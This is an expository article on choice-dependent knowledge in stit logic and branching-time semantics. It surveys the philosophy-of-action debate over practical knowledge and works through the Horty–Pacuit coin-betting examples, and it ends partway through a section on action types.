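# Knowledge that depends on what the agent chooses

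## Moments, histories and choices

Choice-dependent knowledge is knowledge that an agent has if it makes one choice and lacks if it makes another. Someone who stops at a fork in the road and decides to go left ordinarily knows that she will go left. If she had decided to go right, she would not have known this, because it would have been false. If both roads really are open to her, the state of the world at the moment of choice does not by itself determine what she knows. Philosophers of action have written about such knowledge for decades. More recently, some logicians have built it into formal models of agency, while others have deliberately excluded it. They disagree about whether an agent's knowledge can differ while the present state of the world stays the same, whether an agent with such knowledge must also know that it has it, and what such knowledge implies about duty and blame.

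Most of the formal work starts from one model, a tree of possible courses of events in which agents make choices. Several of the disputes are about a single detail of this model.

### The tree

The model starts with a set of moments, ordered from earlier to later. A moment is a snapshot of the whole world at an instant. If two different moments both come before a third, one of those two must come before the other, so every moment has a single line of moments behind it. The moments ahead can branch. Two moments can both come after a moment m while neither comes before the other, and they then lie on different branches.

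A history is a complete path through the tree, meaning a set of moments in which one of any two is earlier than the other, and to which no further moment could be added without breaking this order. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) describes a history as one of the possible complete courses of events in the world. The word misleads newcomers because a history in this sense includes the future. For example, the history on which the traveller goes left contains everything that happens after she does.

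According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025), Saul Kripke first sketched these trees in a September 1958 letter to the logician Arthur Prior, who developed the idea during the 1960s. Richmond Thomason developed the treatment of truth in an open future from 1970 on. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu based a theory of agency on the trees in a 2001 book. They knew that a moment, as a snapshot of the entire universe at an instant, fits Newton's physics but not Einstein's, and they kept it as a useful approximation.

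The branches represent what can still happen, not what somebody is unsure of. A traveller who has forgotten whether she came from the north or the east has only one past in the tree, even though both are possible for all she knows. Belnap, Perloff and Xu insisted on this distinction because the ban on backward branching makes no sense if the branches represent ignorance. The model later adds a separate device for ignorance.

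### Truth at an index

Let m be the moment when the traveller stands at the fork, and suppose that exactly two histories, h1 and h2, pass through it. Just after m, she turns left on h1 and right on h2. L stands for "she will turn left" and R for "she will turn right".

She turns left at some later moment on h1, but at no later moment on h2. Since m lies on both histories, m alone does not determine whether L is true. The usual remedy is to evaluate sentences at an index, written m/h, which pairs a moment with a history through it. "It will be that φ" is true at m/h exactly when φ is true at some later moment on h, and "it was that φ" is true at m/h exactly when φ is true at some earlier moment on h. So L is true at m/h1 and false at m/h2. EASSS's *Logics of agency* (2018), a set of lecture slides from the European Agent Systems Summer School, describes this step as exploding each moment into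 its indices, one for each history through it.

Other treatments of the future tense evaluate sentences at a moment alone, without a history. Prior favoured one, called Peircean, on which "it will be that φ" is true at a moment only if φ comes true on every history through that moment. At the fork this makes both L and R false, although the traveller is certain to turn one way or the other. It also removes the distinction between what will happen and what will inevitably happen. Another approach marks one history in the tree as the actual future and evaluates the future tense on that history, but its defenders then have to explain what "will" means at moments that are not on it. Evaluation at an index, called Ockhamist, avoids these problems. "She will turn left or she will not" is true at every index, and so is the claim that if she is turning left now, then yesterday it was the case that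 she was going to turn left.

But when the traveller says "I will turn left", she speaks at a moment, and nothing at that moment determines which history to use in assessing what she says. Thomason responded by defining truth at a moment as truth on all the histories through it. Thomason (2007), in *Truth After the Fact in Indeterminist Tense Logic*, states the indeterminist idea behind this definition, that a sentence can be true at a moment with several futures only if its truth depends only on what has happened up to and including that moment. By this standard, L is neither true nor false at m.

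If knowing requires truth, and the relevant truth is truth at a moment, then nobody knows anything about the open future. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as a standing problem for Thomason's account. One way to avoid it is to evaluate "she knows" at an index too, so that on the history where she turns left, she can know that she will. Much of the disagreement among the logicians is about whether knowledge can be evaluated this way.

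### What is settled and what is still possible

Two operators compare the histories through a moment:

- □φ ("it is settled that φ") is true at m/h when φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ through m.
- ◇φ ("it is still possible that φ") is true at m/h when φ is true at m/h′ for at least one history h′ through m.

The sentence L ∧ ◇¬L is true at m/h1. The traveller will turn left, but she could still do otherwise. The two conjuncts are consistent because L describes only h1, while ◇¬L describes the whole set of histories that includes h1. By the same clauses, □L is false at both indices and □(L ∨ R) is true at both.

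These possibilities change with time. Once she is down the left-hand road, only h1 passes through the moment she has reached, and from then on it is settled that she turned left. What has already happened is always settled, but a sentence in the past tense may not be. "Yesterday it was the case that she would turn left today" seems to be about yesterday, but when she stands at the fork it is true on h1 and false on h2.

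### Choices

The tree described so far does not represent action, and it would look the same if the traveller were a leaf carried along a dividing stream. Stit theory, whose name is short for "sees to it that", adds agents. Perloff (1991), in *Stit and the language of agency*, dates the sentence form to a paper he and Belnap published in 1988. He compares it with earlier attempts by G. H. von Wright, Roderick Chisholm, Anthony Kenny and Héctor-Neri Castañeda to treat agency as a modality, an operator that, like "necessarily", applies to whole sentences. Donald Davidson had rejected such treatments. Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, say that the tradition concentrates on an agent's seeing to it that something holds and leaves aside the actions by which the agent does so. The basic theory therefore has no names for repeatable kinds of action, though some authors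 add them.

In this theory, a choice is a set of histories. For each agent and each moment, the model divides the histories through that moment into non-overlapping cells that together cover all of them (a partition). Each cell is one choice open to the agent, and choosing confines the course of events to one cell. The traveller's partition at m has two cells, {h1} and {h2}. An agent with no choice at m has a single cell containing every history through m, which covers the case of the leaf.

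The stit operator makes [i stit]φ true at m/h when φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the same cell of agent i's partition as h. At m/h1, the traveller's cell is {h1} and L is true, so [i stit]L is true there. At m/h2, [i stit]L is false.

Each of the traveller's choices leaves a single history, so she guarantees everything that happens next. Her case is slightly misleading, because most choices leave more than one history. In an example from John Horty, used in the EASSS slides, a gambler can either stake five dollars or refrain. Gambling leaves one history on which he wins ten dollars and another on which he loses his stake. On the winning history, he sees to it that he gambles but not that he wins, because his cell also contains the history on which he loses.

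Under this version of the operator, named after Brian Chellas, an agent also sees to whatever is already settled. If the sun rose this morning, it rose on every history in the traveller's cell, so she "sees to it" that it rose. "Guarantees" is therefore a better English reading than "brings about". A stronger, deliberative version also requires that φ is not already settled.

The partitions must meet two conditions. The first is that histories that have not yet separated must lie in the same cell. Suppose the left-hand road forks again at a village further on. The two histories that separate at the village run together through the first fork, so no choice at the first fork can separate them. At the first fork, the traveller can guarantee that she takes the left-hand road but not which way she leaves the village, even if she has already planned it. The second condition is the independence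 of agents. Whatever choice each agent makes at a moment, at least one history lies in all of those choices, so no agent can remove another's option by choosing at the same time.

### Knowledge

To represent knowledge, the model also needs a relation, written ~, that links the indices an agent cannot tell apart. The agent knows φ at an index, written Kφ, when φ is true at every index linked to that one. This definition comes from the epistemic logic that Jaakko Hintikka set out in 1962, in which knowing something means that it holds in every situation compatible with one's information.

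Stit logicians usually define the relation on indices rather than moments. Everything above, including all the facts about roads and choices, doesn't determine what the traveller knows, because one can define the relation in two ways.

First let ~ link m/h1 and m/h2. She knows at an index that she will turn left (KL) if and only if L is true at every index linked to it. L is true at m/h1 but false at m/h2, so KL is false at both indices. She knows that she will turn one way or the other, since L ∨ R is true at both. She also knows that turning left is possible.

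Now suppose ~ links each index only to itself, so that KL is true at an index exactly when L is true there. KL is then true at m/h1, where L is true, and false at m/h2, where L is false. At m/h2 she knows R instead.

| Sentence | Linked: m/h1 | Linked: m/h2 | Separated: m/h1 | Separated: m/h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L (she will turn left) | true | false | true | false |
| [i stit]L (her choice guarantees it) | true | false | true | false |
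| K(L ∨ R) (she knows she will turn one way or the other) | true | true | true | true |
| KL (she knows she will turn left) | false | false | true | false |
| ◇KL (it is possible that she knows it) | false | false | true | true |
| □KL (it is settled that she knows it) | false | false | false | false |

The two versions agree on every sentence that does not contain the knowledge operator K. The roads and her options are the same, and on h1 her choice guarantees the same left turn. But under the first version, she guarantees the left turn without knowing that she will make it. That could describe a sleepwalker, but it is an odd description of someone who has just made up her mind, unless "knows" covers only the information she had before deciding. Showing which version is right requires an argument about what a person comes to know by deciding, which the tree does not provide.

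The relation can also link indices at different moments, and often has to, because agents often do not know where they are in the tree. In an example from the EASSS slides, Ann is blind and stands by a light switch that she can toggle or leave alone. She cannot tell whether the light is on. If the relation links her toggling when the light is off to her toggling when it is on, and likewise for leaving the switch alone, then she can tell which choice she is making but not what it will do. She knows that one of her choices will result in light whether the light is now on or off, so K◇[i stit]φ is true, where φ is "the light will be on". But toggling results in light only if the light was off, and leaving the switch alone only if it was on. She therefore has no choice that she would know to result in light, and ◇K[i stit]φ is false. The order of the operators distinguishes knowing that some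 choice would work from having a choice that one would know to work.

### What the logic assumes about knowledge

Logicians normally require ~ to be an equivalence relation: every index is linked to itself, links run both ways, and whatever is linked to a linked index is itself linked. These requirements give K the logic called S5, whose characteristic principles are easy to say in words:

- Truth: if one knows φ, then φ is true (Kφ → φ).
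- Positive introspection: if one knows φ, then one knows that one knows it (Kφ → KKφ). Philosophers call this the KK principle.
- Negative introspection: if one does not know φ, then one knows that one does not (¬Kφ → K¬Kφ).

Whatever the agent knows at an index is true there, because every index is linked to itself. For positive introspection, suppose the agent knows φ at some index, and take any second index linked to it. Every index linked to the second is also linked to the first, so φ is true at all of them and the agent knows φ at the second index too. Since the second index was arbitrary, the agent knows at the first that it knows φ. Negative introspection is similar. If the agent does not know φ, then φ is false at some index linked to the agent's own. That index is also linked to every index the agent cannot rule out, so the agent does not know φ at any of them, and therefore knows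 that it does not know φ.

This idealises human beings. A person who is sincerely mistaken believes she knows something that she does not know, which violates negative introspection. Under the clause for K, agents also know every logical consequence of what they know. Most researchers in this area accept the idealisation because it gives them a simple and well-understood logic.

All three principles hold for the traveller under either version of the relation, including the one on which her knowledge varies with her choice. When ~ separates the two indices, KL is true at m/h1, and because m/h1 is linked only to itself, KKL is also true there. At m/h2 she does not know L, and she knows that she does not.

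### Moment-determinate sentences and moment-determinate knowledge

A sentence φ is moment-determinate at m if it has the same truth value on all the histories through m, that is, if □φ ∨ □¬φ is true at m. "The light is on" is an example, if its truth depends only on the state of the lamp at that moment. Any sentence that begins with □ or ◇ is also moment-determinate, because these operators quantify over all the histories through the moment. L and [i stit]L are not moment-determinate at the fork. *Explicit justification stit logic* (2017), which combines stit with a logic of proofs, notes that joining moment-determinate sentences with "and", "or" and "not" produces moment-determinate sentences.

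Applied to knowledge, the idea becomes a principle:

Kφ → □Kφ

An agent's knowledge is moment-determinate when, for every φ at every index, if the agent knows φ, then it is settled that the agent knows φ. It follows that if the agent does not know φ, this is settled too. If the agent knew φ on one history through a moment but not on another, it would be settled on the first history that the agent knows φ. The agent would then know φ on the second history as well, which is a contradiction.

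In the case where ~ links m/h1 and m/h2, the traveller knows the same things on both histories, and the principle holds. In the case where ~ separates them, KL is true at m/h1 but □KL is false, so the principle fails. Her knowledge that she will turn left is then choice-dependent (KL ∧ ◇¬KL), but her knowledge that she will turn one way or the other is not. An agent can therefore have both sorts of knowledge at once.

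Given that ~ is an equivalence relation, the principle holds for all sentences, under every assignment of truth values, exactly when ~ links every pair of indices that share a moment. If it does, two indices at the same moment are linked to the same indices, so the agent knows the same things at both. If it leaves some pair m/h and m/h′ unlinked, then under some assignment a sentence is true at exactly the indices linked to m/h. The agent knows that sentence at m/h but not at m/h′, where it is false.

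Moment-determinacy also limits what anyone can know. If Kφ implies □Kφ, and Kφ implies φ, then Kφ implies □φ, so an agent knows only what is already settled. The traveller therefore does not know that she will take the left-hand road as long as the right-hand road is still open to her.

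## Knowing what one does by deciding to do it

Many philosophers of action hold that when the traveller at the fork decides to go left, she knows that she will. She would not know this if knowledge were always moment-determinate. If these philosophers are right, a short argument shows that her knowledge depends on her choice.

### The argument

Let A stand for "the agent does a". Suppose that three things hold at a moment m, on a history h through it:

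1. The agent knows that it does a (KA).
2. Not doing a is still open to the agent (◇¬A, where a history without a belongs to another of the agent's choices).
3. Knowledge implies truth (KA → A, at every index).

By premise 2, the agent chooses differently on some history through m and does not do a there. By premise 3, it therefore does not know on that history that it does a. The result is KA ∧ ◇¬KA, which is choice-dependent knowledge.

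The argument assumes only that knowledge implies truth. It does not use the relation ~ or the logic S5, so it also applies to an agent that knows things without knowing that it knows them, overlooks its own ignorance, or misses consequences of what it knows. Rejecting the KK principle therefore does not avoid the conclusion, nor does accepting the conclusion give a reason to reject the principle.

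The argument does not apply to belief, because belief does not imply truth. A traveller could be equally convinced on both histories that she will go left but be right on only one, so her knowledge would differ between them. Whether her state of mind could also differ between histories that share the whole present is a separate dispute.

### Three ways to resist it

Someone who rejects the conclusion can deny premise 1. On this view, the agent knows what it intends or is trying to do, but learns what it is actually doing only as it sees the results.

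Anyone who thinks that the alternative has gone by the time the agent knows what it is doing will reject premise 2. A determinist will say that there was never an alternative, since a tree without branches has only one history through each moment. Others might say that the traveller decides earlier, and that by the time she knows she will go left, she goes left on every remaining history. This second reply has two difficulties. First, people who have made up their minds can usually change them. Second, the same question arises at the earlier moment. If she knew what she was deciding while she could still have decided otherwise, all three premises hold at that moment.

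One could also deny that knowledge should be assessed at an index. If it is assessed at a moment alone, by Thomason's standard of truth, then nobody at the fork can know that the traveller will turn left. The drawback, as Newstead (2006) points out in *Knowledge by Intention?*, is that nobody would ever know what she was going to do until she started doing it.

Hardly anyone rejects premise 3, although Elizabeth Anscombe, whose work started much of this literature, seems to reject it in one passage. Most of the debate in the philosophy of action is about premise 1.

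### Certainty that comes from deciding

Hampshire and Hart (1958), in *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, wrote about a kind of certainty that people have about their own actions. According to Ogleznev, of Tomsk State University, their thesis is that this certainty is necessarily connected with deciding to do something, and also with intending to do it and doing it intentionally. If so, a traveller who still has no idea which way she will go has not yet decided. What she becomes certain of depends on whether she decides to go left or right.

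Later writers most often start from the account in Anscombe's *Intention*, first published in 1957. Anscombe distinguished expressions of intention from estimates of the future by the kind of justification people give for them. A friend who predicts that a traveller will go left may cite the traveller's habits as evidence. When the traveller is asked why she is going left, she answers that the road leads to the market, which is a reason for going rather than evidence that she will go.

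Anscombe called an agent's knowledge of her own intentional actions practical knowledge, and held that she has it without observation. Schwenkler (2011), in *Perception and Practical Knowledge*, quotes Anscombe's main example. She opens a window, and someone who hears the noise asks what she is doing. She answers "Opening the window" without first checking what her body is bringing about. The window also throws a spot of light on the wall. She can know that she is causing this only by noticing it, so in Anscombe's view she is not doing it intentionally.

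Anscombe herself raised the obvious objection. Painting a wall yellow requires paint to go onto the wall, and a painter seems to know that this is happening by looking. Schwenkler thinks that attempts to explain how she could know it independently of her senses have failed. In his view, the agent's awareness of her action is non-observational because of its role in causing the action, and she can have this awareness while relying on her eyes throughout.

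If all knowledge of action came from observation, it would come too late for the argument. Newstead cites an estimate that sensory feedback from a movement takes about 50 to 250 milliseconds to arrive. By then it is settled that the movement has begun, so premises 1 and 2 would never be true at the same time. She doubts that people know what they are doing in this way, since someone writing a word knows which word it is before finishing it.

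Anscombe also made the stronger claim, in a phrase borrowed from Aquinas, that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". Kieran Setiya's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Intention* (2009) interprets this as a claim about form, meaning that the knowledge is part of what makes the event an intentional action of that kind. Kirley (2022), in *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success*, likewise reads her as holding that what happens is not the execution of an intention unless the agent has practical knowledge of it. If so, practical knowledge by its nature depends on choice. In the history where the traveller goes right, there is no intentional left turn and so no practical knowledge of one.

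In the passage that seems to reject premise 3, Anscombe imagines closing her eyes and writing "I am a fool" on a blackboard. She says her knowledge would have been the same if the chalk had failed and no words had appeared. She then has someone remark that this would be a funny sort of knowledge, since it would still be knowledge when what was known was not the case. Commentators disagree about whether she accepted this. Shepherd and Carter (2022), in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action*, side with Frost, who argues that knowledge of any kind requires a non-accidental match between the knower's mind and the facts. But even if premise 3 is false and practical knowledge can survive the chalk's failure, it still depends on choice. She chose to write both on the history where the chalk works and on the one where it fails. On a history where she chose to leave the board alone,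 she would have no such knowledge.

Michael Thompson's reading of Anscombe makes more difference, because it limits practical knowledge to actions in progress. On his view, someone making tea knows that she is making it even if the telephone rings and she never finishes. Once the traveller is walking down the left-hand road, it is settled that she is walking down it, and her knowledge of this can be the same on every history. The argument does apply before she sets out, when she might still not go. It also applies to her knowledge that she will reach the market, but Thompson does not count that as practical knowledge.

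Haase (2018), in *Knowing What I Have Done*, objects to leaving completed action out of practical knowledge. An agent who knows that she is walking to the market must know how far she has got, and Haase argues that she knows this in the same practical way. In his example, Oedipus needs witnesses to discover that he has killed his father, but he already knows without them that he once killed a man on the road, and his inquiry depends on that knowledge. Knowledge of a completed action can be the same on every history even if the agent originally had it by choosing.

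### What entitles an agent to be sure

The traveller's certainty can look like mere confidence if it does not come from evidence. Paul Grice wrote in 1971 that forming beliefs about one's future actions without sufficient prior evidence would make deciding "a case of licensed wishful thinking". Defenders of practical knowledge have answered him in several ways.

David Velleman argued in 1989 that an intention is a kind of expectation that brings about its own fulfilment. The agent wants to understand what it is doing, so it tends to do what it expects to do. It gains evidence for the expectation only as it forms it, because it then knows what it intends and that its intentions are usually effective. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists two objections. Michael Bratman pointed out that if people tend to do whatever they expect to do, then someone who expects to trip on a step should be drawn to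 trip on it. In the other objection, a person at the edge of a chasm has no evidence that she can jump it, but knows that believing she can would make her succeed. Velleman's standard allows her to form the belief. To many critics this looks like faith, and a poor model for an ordinary decision to turn left.

Setiya's own answer appeals to know-how. He holds that intending to do something partly consists in believing that one is doing it or will do it. Beliefs normally need prior evidence, but this one does not if the agent exercises its knowledge of how to do the thing in deciding to do it, and also knows that it will do it if it intends to. The traveller knows how to turn left and knows that she turns when she means to, so she may form the belief by forming the intention. Schwenkler replies that able people sometimes fail. Someone who knows how to paint a wall a perfectly even yellow may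 still have to look to know that the paint is going on evenly this time. This seems right about the wall, where conditions matter as much as skill. The objection is weaker in the traveller's case, since a healthy adult on a clear road has little reason to look down to find out which way she is walking.

Lucy O'Brien and Yannig Luthra instead appeal to entitlement, a warrant to believe something without having evidence for it. Lam (2023) sets out Luthra's version in *Dialectic Delicacies in Arguing for Agential Knowledge*. Luthra argues that norms of practical reason apply to people, who must act intentionally to comply with them. A norm can apply to someone only if she can know whether she is doing what it requires, so people must have warrant for their beliefs about their own intentional actions.

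Lam argues that this reasoning fails both as a proof and as an explanation. As a proof, it shows only that agents have warrant of some kind, which even those who think the warrant comes from observation accept. As an explanation, it derives what agents can know from what they ought to do, whereas obligation normally depends on ability. Lam concedes that a defender might insist that obligation explains ability in this one case, but considers this ad hoc.

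Lam's objection does not challenge premise 1. Lam accepts that agents know what they are doing and that their warrant does not come from observation, and has elsewhere compared their knowledge with an example from Saul Kripke. Someone who stipulates that "one metre" is to be the length of a certain stick knows without measuring that the stick is one metre long, although it could have had another length. The comparison suits the traveller well because she knows, without checking, something that could have been otherwise, and she would not know it if she had not made the decision.

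If warrant comes from being a rational agent, the traveller has it on both histories. On h1 it covers her belief that she is going left, and on h2 her belief that she is going right. On such an account, her choice changes what she knows but not her standing as a knower.

### Inferring the action from the intention

Grice thought that people know what they are about to do by inferring it from the state of their own will and from premises about what they are able to do. Sarah Paul defended a similar view in 2009. In her account, the traveller knows that she intends to go left, has evidence that she generally does what she intends, and sees nothing in the way. She concludes, usually without being aware of any reasoning, that she is going left. Paul's view has the advantage of treating knowledge of action much like other knowledge, and it explains why people lose confidence in their plans when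 they learn of an obstacle.

Inferred knowledge can depend on the agent's choice, even though the evidence must come before the conclusion, as long as the intention did not exist before the choice. Suppose that the traveller has no intention either way until she reaches the fork, and forms one there. On h1 she intends to go left and infers that she will. On h2 she intends to go right and infers that she will. Both her evidence and her conclusion vary with her choice. Paul (2012), in *How we know what we intend*, makes this easier to accept, because she holds that people commonly learn what they intend by deciding, without having to look inward for an intention already there.

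Suppose instead that she decided at breakfast to take the left-hand road and has believed ever since that she will. She arrives at the fork with the same intention and the same belief whichever history she is on, but on h2 she changes her mind at the last moment. Until then, her reasoning is the same on h1 and h2. So if she knows on h1 that she will go left, her knowledge still varies with her choice, as the argument requires, but only because her belief is true on h1 and false on h2.

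Newstead's causal account has the same two cases. She proposes that an agent knows it is doing something when it is doing it, believes that it is, and believes this because of its intention. The intention causes both the action and the belief, so if the agent forms the intention in making the choice, the action and the belief vary together. For future actions, an earlier intention causes both the agent's foreknowledge and the action.

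An opponent can use the timing of these causes against premise 2. In Benjamin Libet's experiments, which Newstead discusses, people moved whenever they felt the urge and reported when they had felt it by noting the position of a moving spot on a clock dial. They placed the urge about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but electrical activity in the brain began building up some 300 to 500 milliseconds before it. If that activity had already settled the movement, they could no longer refrain from moving by the time they were aware of deciding. Newstead answers that watching the clock may have delayed the reports, and that moving on an urge may not be intentional action. An inferentialist could also argue that the inference itself takes time and ends only after the alternative is no longer open. Premises 1 and 2 would then not both be true, though only for agents who are never sure what they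 are deciding while they decide it.

### Intentional action without knowledge

Donald Davidson argued that someone can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. In his example, a man writes heavily on a page, intending to make ten legible carbon copies. He knows only that he is trying, and does not know or confidently believe that he is succeeding. Davidson says that if the tenth copy is coming out legibly, the man is making ten copies intentionally.

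Some defenders of the link, including Gilbert Harman and Velleman, reply that the man intends only to try. This reply is awkward because a man who tries and gets nine copies has not done what he intended. Thompson observes that a normal copier would check the bottom sheet and go over the writing again if necessary, knowing all along what he was doing. If the copier has only one attempt, pressing on the pen is more like buying a lottery ticket. Will Small compares the man to an untrained runner who attempts a four-minute mile and would need luck to manage it.

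In stit theory, the man's choice to press hard includes histories in which the last copy is illegible, so he does not guarantee ten copies and cannot know that he does. He can know that he is writing. In Setiya's example, a patient recovering from paralysis lacks even this kind of knowledge, because her hand is anaesthetised and behind her back, and she clenches her fist without knowing whether she is doing so. She seems to know only that she is trying.

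But even that is enough for the argument. Let A be "she tries to clench her fist". If she knows that she is trying, and could at that moment have not tried, then her knowledge that she is trying depends on her choice. The same goes for deciding. Anyone who rejects the argument by denying premise 1 must deny that people know even what they are deciding or trying to do while they could still do otherwise. Davidson, Grice and Paul did not deny that.

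Shepherd and Carter think that Davidson's example is too easy to dismiss as luck, and replace it with one about skill. In the 2003 baseball season Albert Pujols got a hit in 35.9 per cent of his official at-bats, while the average player got one in 26.3 per cent. Suppose that he intends to get a hit, believes as he swings that he is getting one, and does get one through superb control of the bat. They judge that he gets the hit intentionally, because his control explains his success, but that he does not know he is getting it, because he fails about two times out of three. On a common view, knowledge requires safety, which means that the belief must be true in most similar situations in which the person forms it in the same way. An action can be intentional even if similar attempts fail far more often than that. They add everyday examples, such as cracking an egg without spilling any down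 the side of the bowl.

Shepherd and Carter argue that the batter also lacks knowledge on theories that do not require safety. If knowledge comes from a highly reliable ability to form true beliefs, a success rate below 40 per cent is much too low. If it requires ruling out the relevant alternatives, the batter cannot rule out that he is hitting the ball straight to a fielder.

Carlotta Pavese offers a different defence, that the agent needs to know only that success is sufficiently likely. Shepherd and Carter object with the example of a basketball player who makes half of a certain kind of shot but thinks her chance is a quarter. When she scores, she scores intentionally, even though her belief about the chance was false. John Schwenkler, in a later book, accepts that there are exceptions but calls them "decidedly unusual", which the example of the eggs makes hard to believe. Juan Piñeros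 Glasscock reaches a conclusion like Shepherd and Carter's from a margin-for-error argument, in which a man keeps mopping a floor as the water slowly gets too dirty to clean it.

Their case against a general knowledge condition is strong, but premise 1 requires only that some agents sometimes know what they are doing while they could do otherwise. Pujols may not know that he is getting a hit, but the example allows that he knows he is swinging. Shepherd and Carter themselves leave open the weaker view that anyone who acts intentionally knows what she is doing under some description.

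Safety could still threaten premise 1 in another way. If going right is open to the traveller, a situation in which she goes right is presumably similar to the actual one, which might seem to make her belief that she will go left unsafe. That depends on whether the belief would change with her choice, and so on how she formed it. If she formed it at breakfast and might easily change her mind at the fork, there is a similar situation in which she holds the same belief and is wrong. If she forms it by deciding at the fork, then in the situation where she goes right she has decided to go right and believes that she will, so her belief is true in both situations.

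## The view that the present moment fixes what an agent knows

When the traveller reaches the fork, she has a map, some memories of earlier journeys and a view of both roads. She decides on the basis of this information, and she has it whichever road she takes. Some logicians use the knowledge operator K only for information of this kind. On their view, what an agent knows at a moment is the same on every history through it, so the traveller at the fork does not know (in the sense of K) that she will go left. They can accept that she is aware of what she is doing, but they need something other than K to represent that awareness.

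### Why knowledge should not differ between the options

The best argument for this view comes from deliberation. Someone deciding what to do asks which option is best given what she knows, and this question has one answer only if she knows the same things under every option. Suppose a gambler is about to bet on how a hidden coin lies, and would know it was heads up if he bet on heads but not if he bet on tails. Betting would then be a way of finding out how the coin lies. The advice "bet on heads if you know the coin is heads up" would also be useless to him, because he would know this only if he was already betting on heads.

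Even some critics of the view accept that some knowledge should not depend on the agent's choice. In *Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019) let knowledge in general vary with the choice. But they criticise a system by Emiliano Lorini and colleagues because it allows an agent to lose knowledge by choosing differently, even when the agent supposedly has that knowledge regardless of its choice.

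The view also fits the way computer scientists model ability. In alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman published in 2002, every agent picks an action at each state of a system, and their actions together determine the next state. An agent has the power to bring about φ if one of its actions leads to φ whatever the others pick. The EASSS slides translate such powers into stit, where "agent i can make φ true next" becomes ◇[i stit]Xφ and X means "at the next moment". The translation works for trees in which time moves in steps and the agents' joint choice determines the next moment.

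A state in ATL corresponds to a moment in the tree. ATEL, the epistemic extension of ATL, represents uncertainty as a relation between states. Since a state does not include what the agents are about to do, an agent in ATEL may or may not know which state it is in, but it knows nothing more about what will happen next. Duijf and colleagues (2021) point out the correspondence between states and moments in *Doing Without Action Types*, although they reject the view that the present moment fixes what an agent knows. They add that the ATL counterpart of an index would be a state together with the whole path the system takes through it.

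### The condition of settled knowledge

In stit theory, where ~ links indices, the view becomes a condition on ~:

If m/h ~ m′/h′, then m/h ~ m′/h″ for every history h″ through m′.

If the agent cannot rule out one index at a moment, it cannot rule out any other index at that moment. Duijf and colleagues call this settled knowledge.

When ~ is an equivalence relation, the condition holds exactly when ~ links every pair of indices that share a moment. Since ~ links every index m/h to itself, the condition requires it to link m/h to every other index at m. Conversely, suppose that ~ links all the indices at each moment, and that m/h ~ m′/h′. Then m′/h′ ~ m′/h″ for every h″ through m′, so m/h ~ m′/h″ by transitivity. The principle of moment-determinate knowledge, Kφ → □Kφ, also holds under every assignment of truth values exactly when ~ links all the indices at each moment, so the condition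 and the principle are equivalent.

The simpler formula Kφ → □φ is equivalent to both. It follows from Kφ → □Kφ because knowledge implies truth. For the converse, suppose the agent knows φ. By positive introspection it knows that it knows φ, and applying Kφ → □φ to the sentence Kφ gives □Kφ. Without positive introspection, an agent might know only settled facts, yet know them in some histories and not in others.

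Duijf and colleagues characterise the condition with another formula, Kφ → K□φ, which means that whatever the agent knows, it knows to be settled. This is restrictive, because the traveller at the fork can know something only if she also knows that she can no longer affect it.

Under this condition, one can treat ~ as a relation between moments, much as ATEL treats it as a relation between states. According to Duijf and colleagues, Horty and Pacuit say that their account of ability makes the most sense, and is most useful, when ~ meets this condition.

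### Two bets on a coin

Horty and Pacuit developed their account around a pair of betting games. In both, one player lays a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and then the bettor, agent i, bets on heads or tails. He can see the coin in the open game but not in the hidden game. Let m1 be the moment when he bets if the coin is heads up, m2 the moment when he bets if it is tails up, and W the sentence "the bettor wins".

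| Index | Coin | Bet | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1/h1 | heads | heads | true |
| m1/h2 | heads | tails | false |
| m2/h3 | tails | heads | false |
| m2/h4 | tails | tails | true |

The two games have the same tree, choices and winning histories, and differ only in the relation ~. In the open game, ~ links m1/h1 with m1/h2, and m2/h3 with m2/h4. In the hidden game, it links all four indices. Both relations satisfy the condition of settled knowledge.

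At each moment one of the two bets wins, so ◇[i stit]W is true throughout both games. But only in the open game does the bettor know which bet to place. Duijf and colleagues illustrate the same difference with a face-down deck of 52 cards. A player told to pick the queen of diamonds can do so, because it is in front of her, but she doesn't know which card it is. A formula for ability with knowledge should be true in the open game and false in the hidden one.

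One candidate is K◇[i stit]W, "he knows that one of his choices would win". It is true in both games, because ◇[i stit]W is true at all four indices and therefore at every index the bettor cannot rule out. This failure does not depend on moment-determinacy. Like blind Ann at the light switch, the bettor can know that one of his choices would work without knowing which. ATEL had the same problem. According to the EASSS slides, putting "knows" in front of its ability operator expresses only that the agent knows it has some successful choice. Logicians proposed several corrections from 2004 onwards.

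The other candidate is ◇K[i stit]W, "he has a choice that he would know to win". It is false in both games. At m1/h1 in the open game, he sees that the coin is heads up and bets on heads, which guarantees that he wins. But ~ links this index to m1/h2, where he bets on tails and loses, so K[i stit]W is false at m1/h1. It is false at m2/h4 for the same reason, and at the other two indices because he doesn't win there. Seeing the coin makes no difference, because under K he cannot tell which way he is betting.

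Under the condition of settled knowledge, K[i stit]φ is equivalent to Kφ for every φ. If the agent knows φ, it knows that φ is settled, and any choice guarantees what is settled. Conversely, whatever the agent's choice guarantees is true, so if the agent knows that its choice guarantees φ, it knows φ. Since K does not vary between histories through a moment, ◇Kφ is also equivalent to Kφ. So ◇K[i stit]φ, which was meant to express an ability, is true only when the agent already knows that φ holds whatever it does. With the deliberative stit operator, which requires that φ is not settled, the formula could never be true.

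### Action types and kstit

Betting on heads is the set {h1} when the coin is heads up and {h3} when it is tails up, and basic stit theory doesn't mark these two sets as the same kind of bet. But a bettor who can't see the coin can't choose {h1} rather than {h3}; he can only say "heads". Horty and Pacuit conclude that if ability with knowledge requires the agent to know of some single action that it guarantees φ, that action must be a type rather than a token. Duijf and colleagues report that Horty and Pacuit also think the type is what the agent controls most directly.

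They therefore add a set of action types to the model, along with two functions:

- The label function gives each action token its type. Both {h1} and {h3} have the label "bet on heads".
- The execution function takes a type, an agent and a moment, and gives the token that results if the agent performs that type there. It gives no result where the type is unavailable.

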